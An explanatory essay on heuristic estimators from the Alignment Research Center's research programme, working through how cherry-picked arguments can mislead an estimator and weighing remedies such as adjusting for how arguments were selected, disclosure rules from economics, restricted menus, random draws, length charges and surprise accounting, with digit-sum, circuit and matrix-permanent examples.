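Anchoring requires a defence of φ that survives every later attack. Because the defence comes first, anchoring is much harder to achieve than soundness. The estimator that follows the longest argument fails for every statement, because a longer attack always exists. Much better estimators fail too. Even if the clamped infinite sum is above zero, an explainer can make that look as improbable as they like, whatever arguments came before.

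No estimator could become permanently certain of every truth, even with ideal arguments. Let D be the sentence "no arguments can make this estimator permanently certain of D". If some arguments could, D would be false, and the estimator could never become permanently certain of the true statement "not D". If none can, D is true, and the estimator can never become permanently certain of it. Christiano and colleagues use similar self-reference to argue that some truths must stay uncertain, but they know of no such obstacle to soundness.

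### Limiting the length of the reply

Soundness means little for a statement about a finite object, because an exhaustive check counts as a reply. If a circuit with 300 inputs always outputs 1, evaluating all 2³⁰⁰ cases would prove it. But nobody could carry out that check, and it would not explain why the output is always 1.

Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a version that takes length into account. There should be a constant δ such that, for every true φ and every attack π⁻, some reply π⁺ satisfies

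|π⁺| − log G(φ | π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ.

The vertical bars stand for length in bits, and the logarithm is to base 2. The left side adds the length of the reply to the surprise that remains after it. Surprise is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. The right side is an allowance that grows with the length of the statement and of the attack. In short, answering a misleading case should not take much more space than the case itself.

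The allowance for the statement exists because some coincidences need no explanation. Hilton, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, made this point in an online discussion of a related principle. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each should happen 1% of the time, we should expect about ten of them to happen without any special reason. A longer description selects from more possibilities, so it can pick out a rarer coincidence.

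The allowance for the attack is there because of cherry-picking. Suppose φ takes 1,000 bits, the attack takes 5,000 and δ is 100, for a total allowance of 6,100 bits. A reply of 6,000 bits is good enough if it raises the probability of φ above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That threshold is very low, and with a larger allowance the estimator may not need a reply at all.

Suppose there are 10,000 terms, half equal to +0.01 and half to −0.01, and let φ be the true statement that their total is at most 0. An explainer shows the 5,000 positive terms. φ is then true only if every remaining term is negative, and an estimator that treats those terms as coin flips gives this a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the remaining surprise is 5,000 bits. The attack is longer than that, because it names 5,000 terms and each takes about 13 bits to pick out of 10,000. The estimator therefore meets the standard without any reply to the attack,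 even though it now treats a true statement as practically impossible.

Here, a reply as long as the attack would correct the estimate by showing the negative terms. With the uneven terms of 2 and −1, the reply would have to be about twice as long as the attack. Christiano and colleagues don't think the allowance fully handles cherry-picking. They regard length as only a rough measure of how surprising an argument is, but find it plausible that some better version of the standard exists.

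A later conjecture replaces the exchange of arguments with a single check. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n bits into another of the same length without losing information. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, 2²⁰ inputs end in ten zeros, and about one in 1,024 of their outputs should do the same. We would expect about 1,024 matches, so the chance of none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

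According to the conjecture, there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a string of advice, then accepts or rejects. Every circuit with the coincidence has some reasonably short string that makes the program accept, but 99% of random circuits have none. This protects against selection because an explainer could try every possible string on one of those random circuits without finding one that works. However, the conjecture gives no guarantee for the remaining 1%, and the program returns a verdict rather than an estimate.

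*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose wide neural networks with random weights as the baseline instead of random circuits, which would bring the question closer to machine learning.

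### What linearity and respect for proofs can do

Respect for proofs fixes the estimate of any quantity whose exact value the arguments prove. For example, if they include proofs that a probability is at most 1/2 and at least 1/2, the estimate stays at 1/2 whatever else anyone adds. Respect for proofs also gives soundness for every provable truth, because the proof is a reply that raises the estimate to 1. But that reply may be long, and respect for proofs does not help with truths that have no proof.

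Linearity keeps related estimates consistent, so any argument that lowers the probability of a statement must raise the probability of its opposite by the same amount. Linearity alone does not fix the value of any estimate.

Neyman's estimator for Boolean circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, which has both properties, uses only proofs of linear constraints on the circuits' probabilities of outputting 1, for example that two of them add up to at most 1. It works in four steps:

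1. It checks the proofs and lists the constraints they establish.
2. It adds constraints that relate versions of the same circuit with some inputs fixed. For instance, a circuit's probability is the average of its probabilities with the first input set to 0 and to 1.
3. It uses linear programming, a fast way to solve many linear constraints at once, to find values that satisfy the whole list.
4. It fits a simple additive model of the circuit to those values and uses the model to compute the estimate.

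If no constraint mentions any version of the circuit, the estimate is 0.

An explainer can still steer this estimator by choosing which proofs to supply. Consider the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄).

Our formula is true for 12 of the 16 possible inputs, or 48/64. We can make 64 formulas from it by adding or removing "not" at each of the six places where a variable appears. It is easy to prove that their average probability is 7/8 × 7/8 = 49/64. It is also easy to prove the average over only those formulas that treat one chosen variable the way ours does. Neyman shows how the estimator combines these averages by starting from 49/64 and adding the differences that the separate variables make.

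| Proofs supplied | Estimate |
|---|---|
| average of all 64 formulas | 49/64 |
| the same, plus the average for x₁ | 48/64 |
| the same, plus the average for x₂ | 50/64 |
| the same, plus the averages for all four variables | 49/64 |

An explainer who wants a high estimate can mention x₂ and leave out x₁. The effect is small here, but longer formulas offer more to choose from. The method works well when the explainer doesn't select. In Neyman's test on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, estimates based on all the variables explained 78% of the variation in the true probabilities.

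The third step also leaves the estimate partly arbitrary, because many sets of values usually satisfy the constraints and the program may stop at any of them. Neyman considers a more principled choice, the centre of the region of allowed values. If we know only that the probabilities of three circuits lie between 0 and 1, the centre gives each a probability of 1/2.

Then somebody mentions a fourth circuit, which outputs 1 only when all three of the others do. Its probability can't be higher than any of theirs, and it must be at least their sum minus 2. These bounds hold for any three circuits, so we learn nothing about these three from them. But the fourth probability can vary over a wider range when the other three are fairly high, which shifts the centre of the region and raises the estimate for each of the three from 1/2 to 14/25.

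The explainer can also lower the estimates, to 11/25, by instead mentioning a circuit that outputs 1 when at least one of the three does. So an explainer can choose the direction of the error using arguments that contain no information about the circuits in question. The requirement about irrelevant arguments would forbid this if someone could state it exactly. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues concluded that linearity and respect for proofs are not strict enough to identify a reasonable estimator.

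## Can the estimator allow for how the arguments were chosen?

Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a robust estimate requires reasonable beliefs about how the explainer selected the arguments. If we know that an explainer chose an argument to push the estimate as high as possible, we should also take into account that the explainer found nothing stronger. A heuristic estimator can't do this, because its only inputs are the quantity and the arguments. Given the same arguments, it returns the same estimate whether the explainer chose them neutrally or to push the estimate up.

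Two years later they left open whether an estimator should simply add up the terms it receives or be responsible for noticing the selection.

### What the missing digits tell us

For the twenty digits, the correction is easy. Suppose we know that the explainer has worked out all of them and shows every digit of 5 or more. Then each hidden digit must be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and these average 2. The nine digits shown add up to 60, so the estimate is

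60 + 11 × 2 = 82.

The true sum is 78, and the uncorrected estimate was 109.5. The correction works equally well when the explainer shows low digits instead. If we know that it shows every digit below 5, we expect the hidden ones to average 7, and the estimate is 18 + 9 × 7 = 81.

When each term can take only two values, a reader who knows the selection rule can work out the terms that were left out. Suppose an explainer shows every positive term among the first 300,000 of the infinite sum with signs of +1 and −1. A reader who knew this rule would conclude that every missing term in that range is negative, and could then add up all 300,000 terms. The result would typically be within about 0.2 of the true total.

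### The cost of misjudging the explainer

The correction makes the estimate worse if we are wrong about how the digits were chosen. Suppose an explainer picked nine digits without looking at them, and all nine happened to be high. The other eleven would still average 4.5 in expectation, so the right estimate would be 109.5. A reader who suspected bias and answered 82 would be 27.5 too low on average.

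The error can be larger when the explainer shows less. If a neutral explainer has time for only one calculation and shows that √101 gives a 5, the ordinary estimate is 90.5. A reader who thinks this explainer shows every high digit will conclude that the other nineteen are all below 5, and will estimate 5 + 19 × 2 = 43. That is 35 below the true sum, while the ordinary estimate is 12.5 above it.

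A careful reader would give each rule the explainer might be using a probability and update it on what the explainer shows. Suppose the explainer is either neutral and picks nine digits blindly, or biased and shows every high digit. The neutral explainer's nine digits will all be high about 0.2% of the time (1 in 512). The biased explainer will have exactly nine digits to show about 16% of the time. Nine high digits are therefore about 82 times as likely if the explainer is biased, but the final estimate also depends on what the reader believed beforehand.

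| Initial probability of bias | Probability after seeing nine high digits | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 82.3 |
| 10% | 90% | 84.7 |
| 1% | 45% | 97.0 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 107.4 |

All four readers have seen the same nine correct calculations, and each estimate is reasonable given the reader's starting point. We can't determine from the calculations which starting point to use. To correct for how the arguments were chosen, an estimator would need a further input describing the explainer.

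### Weak arguments that backfire

The problem also comes up outside mathematics. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and says it can still be useful if treated with care. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave some out, and points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who can't inspect the box has to consider what else the arguer would have mentioned if it were true.

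A true argument for a conclusion can be a reason to doubt it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats arguments as random data points from which a reader estimates an average. Without filtering, a point below the reader's current estimate lowers it, but the same point can raise it if the reader knows that somebody has withheld others. Anyone who presents less than their best evidence therefore risks moving the reader away from the conclusion they are arguing for.

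The digits show the same effect. Suppose an explainer knows all twenty, wants a high estimate and may show only one. We know that the explainer will show the highest digit, or the earliest if several are tied. If the explainer shows the 5 from √101, the other nineteen can't be higher than 5, so we expect them to average 2.5. The estimate falls from 90 to 5 + 19 × 2.5 = 52.5, even though 5 is above the default of 4.5.

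With the actual digits, this explainer would show the 9 from √104. We would then learn only that the three earlier digits are not 9s, so we expect them to average 4. The estimate is 9 + 3 × 4 + 16 × 4.5 = 93, close to the uncorrected 94.5. The correction is large only when an explainer who could have chosen a stronger argument shows a weak one.

Correcting for selection also gives the explainer a new way to mislead. Someone who secretly wants a low estimate can pretend to argue for a high one and show only the 5. A reader who corrects for an upward bias then estimates 52.5, lower than the 58.5 an explainer could get from an uncorrected estimator by showing all eleven low digits. So the reader needs to know both that the explainer is selecting and what the explainer wants.

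### Errors that nobody should be able to predict

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues studied what they call the principle of unpredictable errors, which requires that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. This requirement looks as if it might deal with selection. It comes from probability theory, where a perfectly rational forecaster's best guess of their own later estimate is always their current one. If they already knew that tomorrow's evidence would raise their estimate, they would raise it today.

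The simplest formal version is called iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π' taken from it,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π') = G(Y | Π').

The inner G is the estimate from the larger set. The outer G predicts that estimate using only the smaller set. For example, after the calculation for √101, the estimate of the digit sum is 90.5. The prediction of what the estimate will be after the calculation for √102 is added should also be 90.5, because the default estimate for the new digit is 4.5.

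This does not stop cherry-picking, because the formula applies to a set Π fixed in advance. If we choose any of the roughly one million possible sets of roots before looking at the digits, the expected later estimate is 90. An explainer who looks first has not fixed a set in advance, because the choice depends on the digits.

If the explainer shows only digits of 5 or more, each digit has a one-half chance of being shown. The estimator uses the actual values of the shown digits, which average 7, and keeps its default of 4.5 for each hidden digit. It therefore counts each digit as 5.75 on average, so the expected estimate is 20 × 5.75 = 115, while the expected sum is 90. We can predict this error of 25 before the explainer has shown anything, even though the estimator satisfies iterated estimation for every fixed set.

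A reader who knows the rule has no such predictable error. They count a hidden digit as 2, so their estimate averages (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 per digit, or 90 in total. The law from probability theory holds for this reader because they also treat the absence of a calculation as information, which the estimator's version leaves out.

A more elaborate version, error orthogonality, says that no other estimate should help to predict the error either. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

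G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Let X be the digit of √101, and suppose that Π₁ contains the calculation of that digit. If Π leaves the calculation out, the estimate of Y is 90, which tends to be too low when X is high. The average product of the error and X is then 8.25, the variance of a random digit, and we could improve the estimate by adding X − 4.5. If Π includes the calculation, as the rule requires, the estimate already contains this correction, and the average product is zero.

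But error orthogonality again applies only to sets named in advance. When the digits are cherry-picked, we can predict the error from the number of missing digits, because each one makes the estimate 2.5 too high on average. For eleven missing digits, we subtract 27.5 from 109.5 to get a corrected estimate of 82.

Both properties have other problems. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by a trick, which is to recognize questions about its own later estimates and repeat its current one. Because both properties involve the estimator's guesses about its own output, we can learn little from them about how it should handle a simple sum. We would need to know the estimator's code to test it against them.

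### Checking errors over many problems

Christiano and colleagues looked for a replacement that avoids the nested estimates. They call it accuracy, and it measures the errors over a whole collection of similar problems. If D is a probability distribution over problems, and X is something we can compute for each one, the estimator is X-accurate when

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X] = 0,

where E is the average over D. Setting X = 1 requires the errors to average zero. Other choices of X require the estimator to make full use of a particular piece of information. Suppose every problem is to compute Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from the standard bell curve. An estimator that always answers 3b has an average error of zero. But its error is 2a, and the average of 2a × a is 2, so it isn't a-accurate. Adding 2a to its answer would fix this.

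An accuracy test could catch at least some cherry-picking. In this version of the theory, an argument is a program that the estimator runs on every problem, so a selection rule can be part of an argument. For example, a program might compute twenty random digits and report only the high ones. An estimator that used 4.5 for each unreported digit would overestimate the sum by 25 on average and fail the test with X = 1. This check works only if we know the selection rule and can describe the distribution of problems. Even then, accuracy turned out to be very hard to achieve in two fairly simple cases.

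The first case concerns the average product of several related random variables that follow a joint bell curve with means of zero. For four variables, it is

Cov(1,2) × Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3) × Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4) × Cov(2,3).

Each term pairs off the variables in a different way, and with twenty variables there are about 655 million ways. An argument can compute the total for some of these pairings, often very quickly even if it covers a huge number of them. The difficulty is combining two arguments that partly overlap.

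Suppose one argument gives the total of the first and second terms above, and another gives the total of the second and third. Adding the two totals would count the second term twice. Linear regression, the standard way to combine them, finds the weights with the smallest average squared error. Over random covariances, it gives each total a weight of 2/3, because the totals share one of their two terms. If they shared none, each weight would be 1.

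Finding these weights in general requires knowing how many pairings two arguments share. Christiano and colleagues proved that counting these shared pairings is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists do not expect a fast method to exist. The proof turns a logic puzzle into two arguments whose shared pairings correspond exactly to the puzzle's solutions.

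This rules out a fast exact method only for weighted sums, but the researchers conjecture that no other fast method is exact either. They found a way to combine such arguments approximately, by taking random pairings from one argument and checking how many also belong to the other. This method can take exponentially long when the arguments are nearly identical.

The second case is the permanent of a matrix. To compute it, we take one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them together, and add up the products for every way of doing this. A 3 × 3 matrix has six such products. For large matrices, no fast method is known, but the presumption of independence offers three simple estimates. For a 3 × 3 matrix they are:

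- the row estimate, 6/27 times the product of the three row totals;
- the column estimate, 6/27 times the product of the three column totals;
- the whole-matrix estimate, 6/729 times the cube of the total of all nine entries.

If the entries come from the standard bell curve, linear regression combines these as about

0.872 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.298 × whole-matrix estimate.

The combination is accurate over that distribution, but it can give a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive, which is impossible for the permanent. For example, a matrix with 10 in one corner and 0.1 everywhere else has a permanent of 0.204. The row and column estimates are both 0.204, the whole-matrix estimate is about 10.4, and the combined estimate is about −2.7.

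For matrices without negative entries, Christiano and colleagues describe a more natural combination, which multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-matrix estimate. It can't give a negative result, but it gives only 0.004 for this matrix and also fails the accuracy test. They knew of no natural combination that would be accurate and avoid impossible values.

They rejected accuracy for these reasons and also because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary, which they considered perhaps more serious. Accuracy therefore shares a weakness with the correction for a biased explainer, since both depend on a belief that the arguments don't supply. The paper ends without a satisfactory formal version of the principle. By then, the Alignment Research Center had mostly moved on to modelling the statistical behaviour of a network's internal values directly.

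### Readers who assume the worst

Economists have studied how a reader can allow for selection while knowing only what the explainer wants, not the explainer's rule for choosing arguments. The reader assumes that anything missing is as unfavorable to the explainer's goal as possible.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who has data about a product and earns more the more the buyer buys. The salesman may conceal data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can check it or the law forbids false advertising. The salesman may also be vague, as long as the report doesn't rule out the truth. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure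 about Product Quality*, reached a similar conclusion about sellers whose claims buyers can later verify.

In the twenty-digit example, the explainer knows all the digits and wants a high estimate, and the reader knows both facts. At first the reader counts each hidden digit as 4.5, so the explainer shows only digits of 5 or more. Once the reader realizes this and counts hidden digits as 2, the explainer gains by showing the 3s and 4s as well. Then only 0s, 1s and 2s remain hidden, so the reader counts hidden digits as 1, and the explainer gains by showing the 2s. This continues until only zeros are hidden.

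| Digits shown | Estimate before the reader adjusts | New value for each hidden digit | Estimate after the reader adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 109.5 | 2 | 82 |
| 3 or more | 88 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 or more | 82 | 0.5 | 79 |
| 1 or more | 80 | 0 | 78 |

A reader can skip these steps by assuming the worst from the start and counting every hidden digit as 0. The explainer then has a reason to show every digit that isn't 0, and the estimate is exactly 78.

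The same attitude defeats deliberately vague statements. If the explainer says only that the digit of √105 is 0, 7, 8 or 9, a sceptical reader assumes it is 0, so the explainer gains nothing by mentioning the other three.

This protection relies on the explainer knowing everything and being able to show it easily. This is reasonable for twenty digits, but not for the covariances and higher cumulants of a large network. If the explainer can't compute them all, a reader who assumes the worst about the rest will give a very pessimistic estimate even when the network is safe. In the layer of ten units, each with variance 1, a covariance could be as high as 1. A reader who counted every unlisted covariance as 1 would start with an estimate of 100 for the squared sum, when the true average is 10.2.

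### Explainers who may not know

If the reader isn't sure what the explainer knows, the explainer may be silent because they have nothing to report. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers a manager who may or may not have received news about a company. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or none. They can't assume the worst, since that would be too harsh on average, so the manager can safely withhold bad news and disclose only news above a certain level.

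For a single digit, we can work out where that level lies. Suppose the explainer knows the digit with probability q, wants a high estimate and can't prove that they don't know it. The reader must give a missing digit a value v that is correct on average, and the explainer will show any known digit above v. If the explainer hides k digits, from 0 to k − 1, then

v = ((1 − q) × 4.5 + q × (the sum of the hidden digits)/10) / ((1 − q) + q × k/10).

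The first term in the numerator covers an explainer who doesn't know the digit, and the second covers one who knows it and hides it. For q = 1/2, the explainer hides 0, 1, 2 and 3, and v = (2.25 + 0.3)/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 3.64.

| Chance that the explainer knows the digit | Digits the explainer hides | Value of a missing digit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 to 4 | 4.37 |
| 50% | 0 to 3 | 3.64 |
| 90% | 0 and 1 | 1.93 |
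| 99% | 0 | 0.41 |

The reader can be more sceptical when the explainer is more likely to have the relevant information, so less stays hidden. If the reader is certain that the explainer has it, the explainer discloses everything.

The reader's estimates are right on average only if q is right, which gives the explainer a reason to appear less informed. Suppose the reader thinks the explainer has an even chance of knowing each of the twenty digits, but the explainer knows them all. The explainer shows the eleven digits of 4 or more, which add up to 68. The estimate is 68 + 9 × 3.64, or about 100.8. This is better than 109.5, but still almost 23 too high.

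When an explanation of a neural network leaves out a covariance, the reader usually can't tell whether the explainer hid it, never computed it or never thought of it. Under the presumption of independence, the estimator sets the missing covariance to zero in all three cases.

### How hard is it to model an explainer?

A reader who knows a great deal about the explainer may still be unable to compute the correction. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski argued that no program can compute it perfectly in general, even if the explainer never lies. When the explainer states X, the reader should learn both from X and from the fact that the explainer said it. To do so, the reader needs some idea beforehand of how likely the explainer was to make each possible statement.

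Suppose the listener is certain that Carol is honest but thinks she might state any truth. The listener must then give zero probability to Carol saying "program p runs for ever" if p eventually stops, because the statement would be false, and a probability above zero if p never stops.

We could then find out whether any given program will stop by running it while computing the listener's probability more and more precisely. Eventually, either the program would stop or the probability would prove to be above zero. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for telling whether a program will stop. A listener that is itself a program must therefore either treat some truths as things Carol would never say or allow for a small chance that Carol says something false.

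In the discussion of the post, a reader suggested a simpler summary, which Demski thought reasonable: we can't fully learn from the fact that Carol said X, because understanding why she said it could require knowing everything she will ever say. The reader also considered this a familiar point about reasoning with limited computing power, and had expected a result more specific to honesty or filtering. Demski agreed that the post was less useful to people who already knew the earlier work on such reasoning.

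The theorem rules out only a perfect listener, and the digits show that a simple selection rule can have a simple correction. In practice, computation is a larger difficulty. In the layer of ten units, an explainer can choose among about 35 trillion (2⁴⁵) lists of pairs. That example is simple enough that we can see at once which list gives the highest estimate. In a deep network, listing one pair can change the estimate for another, and finding the most misleading list could require an enormous search. To learn from an explainer's failure to find anything stronger, the reader would need to know which lists the explainer tried and what the alternatives would have shown.

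If the estimator uses a fixed rule to adjust for selection, an explainer who knows the rule can search for the list of arguments that makes the adjusted estimate most misleading.

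## Does it help to limit the explainer's choices or charge for arguments?

Limiting the explainer's choices or penalizing it for the arguments it uses may protect an estimator from cherry-picking, even if the estimator can't work out how the explainer chose the arguments. Neither measure requires us to know the explainer's goal.

### Choosing from a menu

Suppose the explainer can't assemble a list of arguments freely, and must pick one of K lists from a menu that somebody wrote before anyone computed the terms. The calculation below is not from ARC's papers. It applies a standard result in probability theory to their sums, under three assumptions:

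- The menu doesn't depend on the values of the terms.
- Each list, taken alone, moves the estimate by zero on average.
- Each list's shift has a standard deviation of at most σ, and large shifts are no likelier than under a bell curve with that spread.

The lists may overlap. For any positive number t, the last two assumptions mean that e^(t × shift) averages at most e^(t²σ²/2) for each list. For the largest shift, e^(t × shift) can't exceed the sum of the same quantity over all K lists, so its average is at most K × e^(t²σ²/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, so e^(t × average largest shift) can't be higher than that either. Taking logarithms gives

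average largest shift ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K).

For a sum of 10,000 terms of ±0.01, σ is at most 1, because even a list of all the terms has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

| Lists on the menu | Limit on the average shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 |
| every possible list | about 50 |

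The last row doesn't use the formula because it would allow a shift of 118, which the explainer can't reach with only about 5,000 positive terms. Limiting the explainer to a menu of 1,000 lists removes more than nine tenths of its power to shift the result. The same limit of 3.7 applies to the average error, since the total of the terms each list leaves out also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at most 1.

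The chance that a given list shifts the estimate by 5 or more is at most e^(−12.5), or about 1 in 270,000. For a menu of 1,000 lists, the chance that at least one does so is at most 1,000 times that, or about 1 in 270. Researchers face the same problem when they test many hypotheses and report the most striking result, and the Bonferroni correction addresses it with the same multiplication. Someone who runs 20 tests and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm must hold each test to a 0.25% chance.

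Research on adaptive data analysis covers analysts who look at some results before deciding what to examine next. If our explainer makes ten successive choices from menus of 1,000, and each menu depends only on the earlier choices, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences and the limit rises from 3.7 to 11.8. Daniel Russo and James Zou proved a more general bound that replaces ln K with the mutual information between the data and the choice, which measures how much the choice depends on the data. An explainer who hardly looks at the values can therefore do little harm, even with an enormous menu.

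The assumption that each list's shift averages zero is the weak point for a trained network, because training creates relations between units that are far from random. In a layer of 100 units with covariances of ±0.01 and random signs, a menu of 1,000 lists would limit the average shift to about 5, compared with about 50 for free choice. But if the menu includes "all pairs of units that respond to similar inputs", and nearly all of those covariances are positive, that single list could shift the estimate a long way, even though its author never looked at a covariance.

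### Drawing arguments at random

An explainer who must accept a random draw has only one option. Since ln 1 = 0, the draw can't shift the estimate on average. If we draw half of the 10,000 terms at random, the estimate typically moves by about 0.7, and its typical error falls from 1 to 0.7.

However, someone other than the explainer has to control the draw. An explainer who privately draws 1,000 random halves and reports the one with the highest total is again choosing from 1,000 options. Any two of these halves share about half their terms, so choosing the best one raises the estimate by only about 1.6 on average, but readers can't tell from the report that the other 999 draws took place.

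A mechanistic estimator never assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Alignment Research Center lets such an estimator pick at random which terms to compute. The estimate is still deductive rather than ordinary sampling, because the estimator keeps its defaults for all the other terms.

Random choice is a poor way to find the few arguments that matter. A layer of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs, so a random list of 10,000 pairs has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including any particular one. If the estimate depends on a single strong relation, an explainer who knows where it is can be far more useful than random selection. This is a reason to let explainers choose their arguments but charge for them.

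### A charge for length

In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues suggest a simple score for an argument π that explains a statement φ:

log G(φ | π) − |π|.

Both parts are measured in bits, as is the limit on the length of a reply. The first part is the negative of the surprise that remains after the argument, and |π| is the argument's length. An argument therefore improves the score only if it removes more bits of surprise than it adds in length. The formula resembles the usual Bayesian score for a hypothesis, which is the logarithm of its prior probability plus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data.

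An exhaustive check doesn't improve this score. Suppose a circuit with eight inputs always outputs 1. It has 256 possible input combinations, and if each had an even chance of giving 1, the result would carry 256 bits of surprise. Checking every case removes all of that surprise, but it takes at least 256 steps, so the score is no better than before. Christiano and colleagues still count an exhaustive proof as a valid explanation, but a very bad one. It leaves us wondering why every step of the proof worked out instead of why the circuit always outputs 1.

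The menu calculation can also be used to set a charge in bits. Choosing from 2ᵇ lists takes b bits, so the limit on the average shift becomes about 1.18 × σ × √b. For the 10,000 terms, an average shift of 10 requires at least 72 bits of choice, and a list fixed in advance has at most a 2⁻⁷² chance of shifting the estimate by 10. If the explainer is charged one bit for each doubling of the menu, the total charge is therefore about equal to the surprise, in bits, of the shift that the search can produce.

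The charge works well when an explainer has to name the selected terms one by one. Suppose the explainer wants to support the false claim that the twenty digits add up to more than 100. By default the claim has a probability of about 21%, or 2.3 bits of surprise. Showing the nine digits that are 5 or more raises the probability to about 83%, or 0.3 bits. But there are 167,960 ways to choose nine of the twenty digits, so naming those nine takes log₂ 167,960, or about 17.4 bits. Showing them reduces the surprise by only 2 bits, so the score falls from −2.3 to about −17.6.

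But the explainer can describe the same selection with the rule "every digit of 5 or more". If a rule can only be "at least" or "at most" followed by a digit, there are 20 possible rules, and picking one takes just 4.3 bits. The rule saves more bits on larger sums because its length stays the same.

For the 10,000 terms of ±0.01, the false claim that the total is above 40 has about 1,190 bits of surprise by default.

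| Argument | Length in bits | Remaining surprise in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1,190 | −1,190 |
| a list of the 5,000 positive terms | about 10,000 | almost 0 | about −10,000 |
| the words "every positive term" | 152 | almost 0 | −152 |

The length charge rejects the list but rewards the rule, even though both support the same false claim. The rule's wording takes only 152 bits at 8 bits per character, but applying it requires computing all 10,000 terms, which the charge doesn't count. The menu calculation doesn't cover this case either, because a rule that depends on the values shifts the estimate by about 50 on average, not by zero.

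We might also penalize running time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now thinks that a network's structure is probably best described by some form of compression that takes computing time into account. Its example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any training data from people. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning method and a random seed would reproduce the network, but only by repeating the training. A useful description might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. ARC has not turned this into a penalty for arguments. A standard measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length would be too lenient here, because 10,000 steps would add only about 13 bits to the penalty for the rule.

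Another remedy is to make the estimator use everything an argument computes. To run a rule that selects the high digits, the estimator must compute all twenty. If it uses only the rule's output, it still returns 109.5, but if it also uses the eleven rejected digits, it returns the true sum of 78. This would prevent explainers from using a rule to cherry-pick, but they can still select the digits privately and submit a plain list.

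### Counting surprise instead of length

Length is only a rough guide to surprise, since a long argument may consist mostly of routine steps, while a short one may depend on a remarkable coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by Jacob Hilton, replaces length with a count of the surprises inside the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

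The first part counts how often the explanation "worked out" for no apparent reason, or how many free choices it contained. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. Both are in bits, and a lower total is better.

Hilton's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Its top half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. Without an explanation, the circuit's output of TRUE on all 256 input combinations has 256 bits of surprise.

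We can first note that the last gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, while in the other seven pairs, both do or neither does. Checking the 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The pattern makes corresponding wires tend to disagree, with a correlation of −1 at the inputs that halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

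Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
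| plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and removes barely more than that, so it looks almost worthless on its own. It becomes useful only with the last step. A search that kept only large immediate improvements could easily miss the best explanation.

ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. Hilton built this circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it, so any further structure would be accidental. By the same test, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorized a set of facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

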